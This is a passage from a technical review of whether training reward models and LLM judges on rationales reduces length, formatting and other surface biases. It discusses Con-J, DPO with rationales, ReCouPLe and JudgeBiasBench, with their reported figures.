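The similar averages hide a large difference in length bias. After training with γ at 1 for verbosity, the two versions had these accuracies on the unmodified test:

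| | Correct answer longer | Correct answer not longer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J with rationales | 68.0% | 58.7% | 9 points |
| Con-J, verdict only | 83.0% | 47.1% | 36 points |

The verdict-only version did worse than chance when the correct answer was not the longer one. The full version still favoured longer answers, but much less strongly.

The full Con-J was also 15 points less accurate than the verdict-only version when the correct answer was longer. With the two groups weighted equally, the full version averages 63.3% and the verdict-only version 65.1%. The untrained model scores 63.4% on the ordinary mathematics test. The test sets differ somewhat, because the planted-bias experiment used filtered pairs, but the figures suggest that at γ = 1 the full Con-J had learned very little about correctness and had mainly avoided being harmed by the bias. It did learn something useful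 when the bias was weaker. In the format experiment, it was clearly better than the untrained model on unmodified pairs up to a γ of 0.67.

Much of Con-J's advantage over the scalar model also comes from the untrained model. Ye and colleagues found that, in the reversed format test with γ at 0.33, the untrained model was already right in 85.6% of the cases where Con-J did better than the scalar model, but in 49.8% of the cases where Con-J did worse. This fits their argument that a judge which keeps generating text retains more of what it learned in pre-training. But a judge could retain that knowledge without writing rationales, so the comparison with the scalar model is weak evidence about their effect.

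The comparison with the verdict-only version is better, since both versions generate text from the same base model. However, the full Con-J was trained on rationales and also writes one before each verdict at test time. Writing "the second answer contains a calculation error" may make the judge check the calculation, whatever its training rewarded. Ye and colleagues doubt that writing a rationale first matters, because rationales did not raise accuracy on ordinary data, and they suggest that mathematics answers already contain the working a judge needs. That is reasonable for a judge with ordinary training, but one that has learned a shortcut from biased data has more to gain from attending to the content. Separating the two effects would require training a judge on rationales and then having it give its verdict first.

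### The argument that rationales act as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its data. Ye and colleagues argue that rationales have this effect. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the verdict. The probability of a verdict is a sum over all the rationales that might come before it,

$$P(y \mid p) = \sum_r P(y \mid r, p)\, P(r \mid p)$$

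and the loss for imitating one judgment has two parts:

$$-\log P(y \mid r, p) - \log P(r \mid p)$$

A judge trained to give only a verdict can rely on a surface feature that predicts the label. A judge that also writes rationales must learn features that predict phrases such as "calculation error", and it can use these features for the verdict too. According to Ye and colleagues, this spreads the bias in the labels over the rationale and the verdict, so the bias has less direct influence on the verdict.

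The equations are correct, but they don't show where the bias goes. They also describe imitation, which has almost no weight in Con-J's training. Under DPO, what counts is how much more probable a whole judgment has become, and that is also a sum of two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(j)}{\pi_0(j)} = \log \frac{\pi(r \mid p)}{\pi_0(r \mid p)} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid r, p)}{\pi_0(y \mid r, p)}$$

If the judge writes that answer 2 contains a calculation error, it will almost certainly choose answer 1, both before and after training. Training can therefore hardly change the probability of the verdict given the rationale. It has to make rationales that favour the labelled answer more probable, so the label still shapes the judge through the rationales it writes.

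Whether that reduces bias depends on the content of the rationales. If the rationales for padded correct answers mostly cite the calculation, DPO teaches the judge to look at calculations. If they mostly call the answer "more complete", DPO teaches the judge to favour length, and gives it more text to learn this from than a label would. The argument therefore depends on rationales carrying less of the bias than labels do. Ye and colleagues stated this premise in 2024, but the 2025 version omits it while still drawing the same conclusion.

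### How much of the bias the rationales carry

The hinted judgments are the main reason to doubt the premise, because their rationales are post-hoc. The prompt includes no instruction to disregard length, and one of Con-J's rationales lists the lack of a detailed explanation as a flaw in an answer. Removing the hinted judgments lowers accuracy on mathematics by 7.6 points, so they are a substantial part of the method.

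Pairing the hints could make this worse. Suppose the correct answer has a redundant summary. A model told that this answer is better might praise its completeness, and a model told that the other answer is better might praise that answer's brevity, with neither rationale mentioning the mathematics. DPO then makes the praise of completeness more probable and the praise of brevity less probable.

The mathematics data make this outcome less likely than it might be with other data. The preferred answer is correct, so a model can usually defend it with a true reason, but can't do the same for the wrong answer. Some evidence also suggests that Con-J's reasons improve with training, although only the verdict is directly supervised. Graduate students rated rationales for 100 pairs and gave Con-J an average of 3.47 out of 5 for correctness, against 2.95 for the untrained model. They rated Con-J after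 ordinary training, though, so the ratings may not hold for a version trained on biased pairs.

The growing mismatch between rationales and verdicts appears in GPT-4o's ratings at six stages of training, but the human raters found only a slight decline in consistency, from 2.91 out of 3 for the untrained model to 2.87 for Con-J. In most of the inconsistent cases, the rationale doesn't clearly favor either answer. For example, it may list a weakness of each. Con-J's verdicts in low-consistency cases were right 59.9% of the time, far below its usual 85.0% but above chance, so some information about the answers seems to reach the verdict without appearing in the rationale. Information about length could reach it in the same way.

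Better rationales seem to produce a more accurate judge. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to divide training judgments into a high-quality and a low-quality group, each with 3,181 examples, and trained one Con-J on each. The judge trained on the high-quality group reached 67.6% accuracy, and the other reached 64.3%. The difference may instead come from clearer questions in the high-quality group, since a model explains those more easily. Ye and colleagues did not repeat the planted-bias test with these two judges, so it is unknown whether better rationales also protect against bias.

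### Earlier experiments on classifiers

The regulariser argument mixes two possible effects. Explanations may help because of their content, or because any additional text gives the model more to learn than the accidental pattern. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) had already tried to separate these effects in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, but for classifiers, which label a text instead of comparing two answers.

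To plant a cue without rewriting any text, the researchers chose 1,000 training examples from each of four datasets so that every text with one label had the cue and no text with the other label did. The cues were a length above the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts, which people would struggle to notice. They then trained GPT-3 either to give only the label or to write an explanation before the label. The test sets did not have the planted link between cue and label.

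The length cue is the planted cue most similar to length bias in a reward model. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy after training on data without a planted cue, followed by the accuracy after training on data with the length cue.

| Task | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, with explanations | Correlation of predictions with length, label only / with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 84.2% → 60.4% | 85.0% → 80.2% | 0.85 / 0.33 |
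| Deciding if one sentence implies another | 91.6% → 69.8% | 89.2% → 76.2% | 0.47 / 0.29 |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0% → 50.4% | 75.0% → 53.4% | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Choosing the more plausible sentence | 97.0% → 91.4% | 95.6% → 89.4% | 0.13 / 0.11 |

Explanations nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from the length cue in fact-checking. They barely helped with offensive posts, where both models were close to guessing, and did not help in the plausibility task, where the length cue lowered both models' accuracy by about six points. Across all cues and tasks, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points and lowered the correlation between predictions and the cue from 0.384 to 0.167.

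To test how much the content mattered, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example the explanation of another example with the same label. On fact-checking and implication, these irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points over label-only training, compared with 10.25 for the real ones. Irrelevant explanations therefore produced a little over a quarter of the benefit. Even this may overstate the effect of simply adding text, because a shuffled explanation still suits the label. The rest of the benefit depended on explanations about the text in question, which supports the view that the reasons themselves teach the model something.

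In this test, predictions on fact-checking correlated with the cues at 0.116 on average after training on shuffled explanations, and at 0.253 after training on real ones. The shuffled average looks better only because a strongly negative correlation for one cue, −0.427, offset positive correlations for the others. The model had started to predict against that cue, which is also a bias.

Ludan and colleagues also tested explanations that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the correct label, much like Con-J's hinted judgments. These explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points in fact-checking and 10.1 in the implication task, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Explanations written to justify a known label can therefore still reduce reliance on a planted cue, which weakens the objection to Con-J's hints, at least where the labels are correct.

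In the implication task, Ludan and colleagues varied the correlation between the cluster cue and the label. Explanations helped only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8. They lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when no cue was planted and raised it by 18.6 points when the cue was perfectly correlated with the label.

In real preference data, the correlation between being longer and winning is far below 0.8. If the longer answer wins a share $q$ of pairs and the order of the answers is random, this correlation is $2q - 1$. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time, so the correlations were 0.11 to 0.26. Con-J's thresholds are more encouraging, since a γ of 0.33 would give a correlation of about 0.33 if longer and shorter correct answers were equally common before the planting. The longer answer would then win about two-thirds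 of the time. The two experiments differ in the models, the tasks and the kind of cue, so neither threshold is likely to apply generally.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied weaker cues that arise naturally in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often appear in pairs labeled as contradictions. Their tests included examples in which such cues point to the wrong label. The models gave the label before the explanation, so an explanation could affect the label only through training. The Con-J experiment does not isolate the effect of training in this way.

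Explanations made several of the models more robust to the cues in sentence pairs when training data were scarce, but made most of the models worse on some of the tests when data were plentiful. In a second task, commonsense questions, training with explanations on the full set of about 7,600 examples tended to make four of the six models less robust, while the large versions of BART and GPT-2 generally improved. The sentence-pair experiments used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Ludan and colleagues used training sets at the bottom of that range, and the mathematics data behind Con-J had about 50,000 pairs before filtering, which is nearer the top.

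This finding may not apply directly to Con-J, because the largest model Ross and colleagues tested had 774 million parameters, about a ninth of Con-J's size, and larger models gained more from explanations in both classifier studies. But it does suggest that the order of rationale and verdict matters. If explanations help reliably only when the model writes them before the verdict, part of the benefit in Con-J probably comes from reasoning at test time.

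### Steering a robot's reward with reasons

ReCouPLe, a method for robots, provides the clearest evidence that training on reasons can work without any reasoning at test time. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trains a scalar reward model that scores a robot's movements without generating text.

In ReCouPLe's example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the annotator prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these preferences perfectly by favouring red, so it may later choose a small red box over a large blue one. ReCouPLe adds the annotator's reason, such as "because the cube is larger".

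A network turns each recorded movement into a vector $\phi$, and a language model whose weights stay fixed turns the task description and the reason into vectors $t$ and $\psi$. The reward is the inner product $\phi \cdot t$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

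This splits the reward into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot t$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot t$. The usual preference loss applies to $r_{\parallel}$ alone. A second term, $(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B))^2$, penalises any difference in $r_{\perp}$ between the two movements. A third term limits $r_{\parallel}$'s share of the reward so that $r_{\perp}$ doesn't vanish.

Suppose that lifting the large red box has $r_{\parallel} = 1.6$ and $r_{\perp} = 1.8$, and lifting the small blue one has 0.8 and 0.6. An ordinary preference loss would be low because it uses the total gap of 2.0. ReCouPLe's preference loss uses only the $r_{\parallel}$ gap of 0.8, and the $r_{\perp}$ gap of 1.2 adds a penalty of 1.2², or 1.44. Training can lower both the preference loss and the penalty only by moving the preference into $r_{\parallel}$, the part of the reward that corresponds to the reason.

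The language model never sees the robot, so "the cube is larger" is only a fixed direction to the network, which could use that direction to represent redness instead of size. The choice of training tasks makes this harder. Hwang and colleagues train on several tasks at once, and the larger cube is red in some (picking up, pulling) and blue in others (placing, pushing), while the stated reason is the same in all of them. Representing size is the simplest way for one direction to account for every preference. An ordinary reward model trained on the same tasks has no such link between them and can learn to favour red when picking up and blue when placing. The reasons probably work here by connecting comparisons in which the accidental feature, colour, predicts the preference in opposite ways.

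The test swaps the colours. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the tasks in each setting, for three reward models: an ordinary multi-task model, one trained with the ordinary preference loss plus a second loss for scoring the stated reason, and the version of ReCouPLe described above.

| Input and number of tasks | Preferences only | Added loss for the reason | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions, sizes and colours; 2 tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
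| Object positions, sizes and colours; 4 tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Camera images, 2 tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Camera images, 4 tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

ReCouPLe has the highest average in all four settings, though its lead over the ordinary model is only 1.4 points with four tasks and no camera. The middle method resembles the extra rationale term that Just and colleagues add to DPO: the model learns about reasons, but the original loss still lets it use any feature. This method made no useful difference when the model received the objects' properties directly. It helped by 18 points with camera images and four tasks, so an added loss can help, but it was less reliable than ReCouPLe.

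Removing parts of ReCouPLe points to the same conclusion. When the term that keeps the rest of the reward equal was removed, accuracy after the colour swap fell by 13 to 15 points, even though the model still trained on every reason. Most of the benefit from the reasons came when training also stopped other features from deciding the preference. Con-J's training has no comparable restriction.

Hwang and colleagues also tried giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. On the colour-swapped picking task, accuracy was 78.3%, against 82.0% with all the reasons and 60.0% for the ordinary multi-task model. If that carried over to text, developers would not need an explanation for every pair. But the reasons in this experiment were unusually good. A program supplied the same true sentence for every comparison, and the task descriptions also mention the larger cube. In a separate test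 with several different reasons and a misleading background colour, a looser version of ReCouPLe reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, against 36.7% and 22.7% for the multi-task model without reasons. Those reasons were also accurate, because Hwang and colleagues derived them from the simulator's reward, and they note that real reasons may be noisy.

### What carries over to open-ended chat

Planted biases allow fair comparisons between training methods because the biased feature and its strength are the same for each method. The Con-J experiment is good evidence that a judge that trains on rationales and writes them is less easily misled by accidental padding than one that does neither. How far this applies to open-ended chat depends mainly on where the bias comes from.

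In the experiments that planted a bias, the labels stayed correct. Ye and colleagues padded the correct answer, and Hwang and colleagues painted the larger cube, which was the right choice, red. A true reason for each preference was therefore always available, even to a model that already knew the label. In chat data, some answers win only because an annotator liked the padding, so an explanation that fits the label must either cite the padding or invent a reason. The planted experiments test whether explanations help a model distinguish a real reason from a feature that happens to accompany it, but not what happens when the surface feature produced the label.

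The untrained model's judgment may also be less reliable in chat than in mathematics. Con-J resisted the planted features partly by staying close to Qwen2's existing knowledge of mathematics. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used to judge chat answers often prefer structured answers even before they are trained as judges, and a method that preserves their initial judgment would preserve this preference too. Qwen2's initial judgment is also weaker outside mathematics. Its accuracy on the creative-writing pairs before training was 53.6%, only slightly better than guessing.

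Those creative-writing pairs are the closest data in the Con-J study to open-ended chat. On them, Con-J reached 72.4% after ordinary training, compared with 69.4% for the scalar model, but the verdict-only version reached 72.6%, so the rationales do not explain Con-J's lead. The test measured accuracy, not bias, and the labels came from human annotators, so a judge with the same preference for length as the annotators would have scored higher.

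## Shorter outputs after preference training with explanations

Just and colleagues (2024) found that adding rationales to DPO made the trained language model's answers much shorter. On one dataset, the average length fell from 2,021 characters to 364. They present this as a reduction in verbosity bias, but answer length is only indirect evidence about a reward, and they did not directly test how their reward responds to length.

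### The loss and the weight on the rationale

For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$, rejected answer $y^-$ and rationale $r$, the full loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x,\, y^+ \succ y^-)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, whose reference model $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. DPO gives each answer a score of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, known as its implicit reward. For the second term, the model receives a prompt to explain why $y^+$ is better than $y^-$.

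In the main experiments γ is 2, which gives the rationales a lot of weight. At the start of training both scores are zero, so the DPO term is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose a rationale has 70 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5. The formula sums over tokens, so −log π(r) is about 48.5, and doubling it gives 97, or 140 times the DPO term. If the code averages over tokens instead, the rationale term is 1.39, still twice the DPO term. Either way, much of the training consists of imitating explanatory text.

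Just and colleagues took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test pairs from each of two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and a two-answer version of UltraFeedback. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but most of the results come from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which also generated the rationales. They fine-tuned it on the preferred answers, then ran one pass of DPO with or without the rationale term.

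### Output lengths on Orca and UltraFeedback

The table compares the average length of answers in the data with the average length of the trained models' answers to test prompts. Just and colleagues give the data lengths in characters, and the models' answer lengths appear to be in characters too, judging by the sample outputs.

| | Preferred answers in data | Rejected answers in data | Outputs after DPO | Outputs after DPO with rationales |
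|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

The preferred answers in Orca are shorter on average than the rejected ones, but the model trained on Orca without rationales wrote answers more than twice as long as the rejected ones. The labels are unlikely to have caused the extra length, because a model that learned a length shortcut from them would probably prefer short answers. The rationales may have made the answers too short, since 364 characters is less than half the average length of a preferred answer.

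UltraFeedback is a better test of length bias because its preferred answers are longer. There, training with rationales reduced the average output length by 37%, to almost exactly the average for the preferred answers. A less biased reward could well produce this result, but the averages could also match if the outputs were too short for some prompts and too long for others.

The sample outputs suggest that at least some of the lost text was padding. In one prompt, a narrator has decided to spend a semester in Finland and daydreams about falling in love. The question is where the narrator will probably be in a few months. Both models answer "Finland" in their first sentence. The model trained with rationales adds one more sentence, while the other continues for several paragraphs about long-distance relationships, including advice to use video calls.

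Training with rationales did not make every answer short. When the prompt asked for an article about two cricketers' first call-ups for Ireland, both models wrote several paragraphs. (The two articles also gave different ages for both players, although the prompt mentioned no ages.)

Training with rationales shortened the models' answers but doesn't seem to have reduced their factual knowledge. Exact-match accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 35.7% with rationales and 34.9% without them after training on Orca, and 33.1% with and 31.5% without after training on UltraFeedback.

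### Nearly equal lengths on AlpacaEval

In an appendix, Just and colleagues report a test in which adding rationales to DPO made almost no difference to answer length. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Orca and collected the models' answers to AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions. One model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before preference training, 1,759 after DPO and 1,750 after DPO with rationales. The other's averaged 1,676, 1,632 and 1,627.

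DPO alone shortened answers by 140 characters in one model and 44 in the other, while adding rationales shortened them by only another 9 and 5. This fits the Orca data, whose labels already favour shorter answers.

Both the raw and the length-controlled win rates rose with DPO and rose further with rationales. Because the lengths were so close, this further gain can't be due to brevity. The GPT-4 Turbo judge apparently found the answers better in some other way, so the gain is good for the method but is little evidence about length bias.

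The difference from the main experiment may come from the prompts. Orca includes many tasks with short answers, such as arithmetic and questions about a paragraph, and a verbose model can pad those answers heavily. AlpacaEval has more open-ended requests, for which a long answer is often reasonable.

The weight on the rationales, γ, may also have been different. In the instructions that Just and colleagues published with their code, the example model for AlpacaEval has γ set to 0.001 instead of 2. In the 70-token example above, that would reduce the rationale term from 97 to about 0.05, a small fraction of the DPO term. This is only a sample command, so it doesn't establish which value produced the published figures. If γ was 0.001, the AlpacaEval test provides little evidence of the effect of heavily weighted rationales on length. If it was 2, the large reduction on Orca did not occur on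 a different set of prompts.

Just and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*. The new abstract still reports faster learning and better final performance but omits the claim of reduced verbosity bias. The omission may be an editorial choice, so it is weak evidence against the original claim.

### How DPO lengthens answers

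Plain DPO often makes answers longer even when the preferred answers in the training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogue data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summary data. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. On dialogue, most of this growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

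Park and colleagues also measured how the implicit reward varied with length, which Just and colleagues did not do. Reward and length were weakly correlated or uncorrelated on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward on answers the trained models wrote.

Part of that correlation follows from how DPO defines the reward. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, and when a model writes an answer, it tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. Each additional token therefore adds to the reward on average, whether or not the model has learned a bias toward length. This also accounts for part of the length gap reported in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). When a DPO model's implicit reward ranked newly generated answers, the winners averaged 1,031 characters longer than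 the losers. With a length penalty, they averaged 21 characters shorter.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes DPO's verbosity to the same kind of sum. Answers of different lengths contribute different numbers of terms to the loss, which can distort the comparison. The paper proposes sampling an equal number of tokens from each answer, which made the trained models less verbose.

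Other changes to the loss shorten answers without explanations. Park and colleagues add $\alpha|y^+| - \alpha|y^-|$ inside the sigmoid, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, so that a pair has less influence on training when its preferred answer is the longer one. This kept outputs close to their length before DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that its altered loss shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance. The 37% reduction that Just and colleagues found on UltraFeedback is within that range, although the models and data differ. DPO with a length correction and no explanations would therefore be a stronger baseline than plain DPO for testing whether explanations shorten outputs.

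Output length can vary widely between training methods even when all of them use labels alone. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), models that started from the same fine-tuned model averaged between 516 and 1,588 tokens on the benchmark ArenaHard, depending on the preference-training method. When the starting point was an instruction-tuned model, the averages ranged only from 505 to 631 tokens. A large change in length after adding a term to the loss is therefore not unusual, and the size of the change depends heavily on the starting model.

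The rationale term could also shorten answers by weakening the effect of DPO. If most of each training step goes into imitating rationales, DPO may not change the model enough to make its answers long-winded. This is probably not the whole explanation. Weaker DPO would bring answer length back towards that of the fine-tuned model before DPO, not below it, but Just and colleagues report that rationales which mention conciseness made answers much shorter than that model's.

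### A judge that favours concise answers

With GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained with rationales beat the plain DPO model in more than 60% of comparisons on both datasets. On Orca, it reached a win rate above 66% against the fine-tuned model, while plain DPO levelled off at around 60%. These results suggest that the model's shorter outputs left out padding and kept the useful content.

However, the judge had to choose the answer that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". A judge that follows this instruction will prefer the shorter of two equally helpful answers, so brevity alone could explain much of the advantage. Just and colleagues took the prompt from an existing code library rather than writing it to suit their method, but these win rates still can't show whether the answers became better or only shorter. The AlpacaEval win rates are better evidence of quality, but they come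 from the test in which the rationales hardly changed the length.

### Learning to write short texts

Training on short rationales may shorten answers by itself. Three general rationales that Just and colleagues print as examples are roughly 310 to 440 characters long, and the 364-character average on Orca falls within that range. With γ at 2, the model is trained heavily to write one short paragraph and then stop, and it may do the same in ordinary answers.

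Imitation is unlikely to be the only cause. After training with rationales on UltraFeedback, answers still averaged about 1,300 characters, and the long cricket article shows the model could still adapt its length to the request. The content of the rationales may also matter, since some praise conciseness, which would directly teach the model to prefer short answers.

One of the study's experiments suggests that the effects of rationale training spread to ordinary answers. Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales between training examples so that they no longer matched the answers. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on correctly matched rationales. This shows that the content of the rationales matters for quality. But the shuffled rationales would be unlikely to do so much damage if the model used what it learned from them only when explaining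 preferences. A tendency to write briefly could spread to ordinary answers in the same way.

Just and colleagues compare these two models only by win rate. The lengths of the shuffled model's answers would help separate the effect of short texts from the effect of relevant reasons, though a model that performs so badly is a poor control. They also varied γ between 1 and 10, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate against plain DPO stayed between 55% and 62%. Output lengths from those runs would show whether answers get shorter as the rationales get more weight.

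### A theoretical case for rationales

Just and colleagues also argue mathematically that rationales help a model generalise. Write $Z$ for the preference label, $R$ for the rationale, $S$ for the prompt and its two answers, and $\theta$ for the trained model. With $n$ training pairs and a constant $c$, they derive these upper bounds on the gap between training loss and test loss:

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta; Z) + I(\theta; S \mid Z)\big)}}_{\text{without rationales}} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta; Z) + \delta + \eta\big)}}_{\text{with rationales}}$$

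The term $I(\theta; S \mid Z)$ measures how much the model learns from the prompts and answers beyond what the labels contain. With rationales, two smaller quantities are supposed to replace it: δ, a limit on what the model learns from the prompts and answers beyond the labels and rationales, and η, a limit on how much the rationales vary once the label is known.

Without further argument, there is little reason to expect either η or δ to be small in practice. Real rationales discuss different questions and mistakes, so they vary widely even among pairs with the same label, which makes η large. Assuming a small δ means assuming that the model learns little about features the rationales leave out, such as length, which is close to the conclusion to be proved. The theorem also describes a model that is given the rationale when it predicts the preference, whereas the actual method trains the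 model to write the rationale.

Even if both conditions held, the bounds would not rule out length bias, because they compare training and test pairs from the same source, and a length shortcut would work about equally well on both.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control would replace each rationale with an accurate text of the same length that gives no reason for the preference, such as a summary of the prompt, and keep the weight γ and everything else the same. If answers became just as short, the reasons in the rationales would not be needed to explain the change. Another run could give the same reasons in three times as many words. If answers then became longer, the model would probably be imitating the length of the rationales.

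These controls would show whether the reasons shorten the answers, but not whether they reduce bias in the reward. Testing DPO's implicit reward would not fully show that either, because this reward is calculated from the language model's probabilities. If imitating short texts makes long answers less probable, their implicit reward falls even if the preference term has not changed how the model treats length.

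A cleaner test would add the rationale term to a scalar reward model, which produces its score through a separate output layer. Experimenters could train one model on real rationales and another on the neutral summaries. A two-sided padding test on both would then show whether the real rationales had made the reward less biased.

There appears to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 that reports output lengths for this method, but studies of other training methods have used similar controls. *BIRD* (2026), which uses rationales to fine-tune models that handle both images and text, tests whether its advantage comes from training on more text. Its rationales are shorter than a competing method's, averaging 159.8 tokens compared with 184.6 for one model and 119.6 compared with 143.8 for another, so the extra benefit can't come from longer rationales.

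*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to the missing control. A small student model learns from a teacher that sees a critique and scores the student's answers. Students trained this way wrote answers averaging 10,200 tokens instead of 5,300, so training with explanations doesn't always shorten outputs. To test whether length explained their better results, the study compared them with students trained with generic feedback. Both groups had median lengths of about 12,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, the students trained with real critiques averaged 54.65 across six benchmarks, compared with 52.87 for those trained with generic feedback.

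## Explaining and scoring judges compared on the same bias tests

Giving generative judges and scalar reward models the same pairs of answers and counting how often a surface feature changes the verdict is a more direct test of bias than output length. Zhou and colleagues built the JudgeBiasBench benchmark to do this. They compared released judges of both kinds on it, then trained both kinds from the same base model. Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once the feature works against the better answer.

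### How the biased pairs were made

For each bias, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset in which people compared two answers to the same request. To test a surface feature, they had the model Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrite both answers, removing or weakening the feature in the better answer and adding it to the worse one, while changing as little else as possible. In their example, a question asks whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The wrong answer might become "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", gain an opening about a "detailed examination of the decimal values", or appear in bold under a heading.

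Seven of the twelve biases concern surface features: length, formatting (which the benchmark calls beauty), assertiveness, cited authorities, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two more concern whether a judge stops preferring the better answer when its writer mentions, for example, being a woman or being black. The last three concern how the two answers are presented: which comes first, whether the prompt claims that most people prefer the worse one, and whether the phrase "wait, wait, wait" appears between them. These three don't apply to a scalar reward model, because it scores each answer separately.

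Any of these features could also make an answer longer. For every bias except length, Zhou and colleagues therefore left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They took this limit from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which found that length began to mislead one of its judges at about that ratio. However, they applied the limit before the rewriting, and a rewrite that adds citations or headings also adds words.

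A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then judged each rewritten pair, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which it agreed with the original human preference. This left 291 pairs for length, 304 for formatting and 351 for assertiveness, so the filter removed 30% to 42% of the pairs for these features. The rewrite had probably made the worse answer better in some of the discarded pairs, but in others the added feature may only have biased Gemini's judgement. If so, the benchmark lacks some of the cases that are hardest for large models that judge in text, which would favour such judges.

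Two PhD students checked a sample of 100 rewritten pairs. The intended feature was present in 95, and the better answer was still better in 97. Formatting rewrites were the least reliable, changing which answer was better in 2 of 16 pairs. Sixteen pairs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if one in eight formatting pairs were mislabeled, a judge with no formatting bias could still have a BSR of about 12%.

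### Released judges on length, formatting and assertiveness

The table shows the BSR of some of the released judges. The first three are generative judges trained to evaluate answers, the next four are scalar reward models, and the last two are general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | Trained generative judge | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
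| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Trained generative judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained generative judge | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
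| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |

Auto-J and Prometheus, which write critiques, do much worse than the newer scalar models. Auto-J loses nearly three-quarters of its correct verdicts when length favors the wrong answer, about six times the rate of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Each rate is based on roughly 200 to 300 correct verdicts, which gives a margin of error of about 3 to 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain differences this large.

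An earlier and much smaller test had similar results. Park, Jwa and colleagues wrote or selected 80 pairs, 17 of them for length bias, in which the wrong answer is misleadingly appealing. On the length pairs, Auto-J was right 11.8% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 17.6%. Four scalar reward models scored between 11.8% and 47.1%. Park, Jwa and colleagues suggest that scalar models benefit from a training loss that directly widens the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, whereas generative judges only learn to produce the right words.

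### Why released models can't isolate the effect of explanations

Auto-J (2023) is built on Llama 2, this version of Prometheus 2 (2024) on Mistral 7B, and the second series of Skywork models (2025) on Qwen3 or Llama 3.1. These base models come from different generations, which probably matters more for generative judges than for scalar ones. When *Long-form RewardBench* fine-tuned both kinds on the same data, the generative models' accuracy depended heavily on the base model, and those built on Qwen scored well above those built on Llama.

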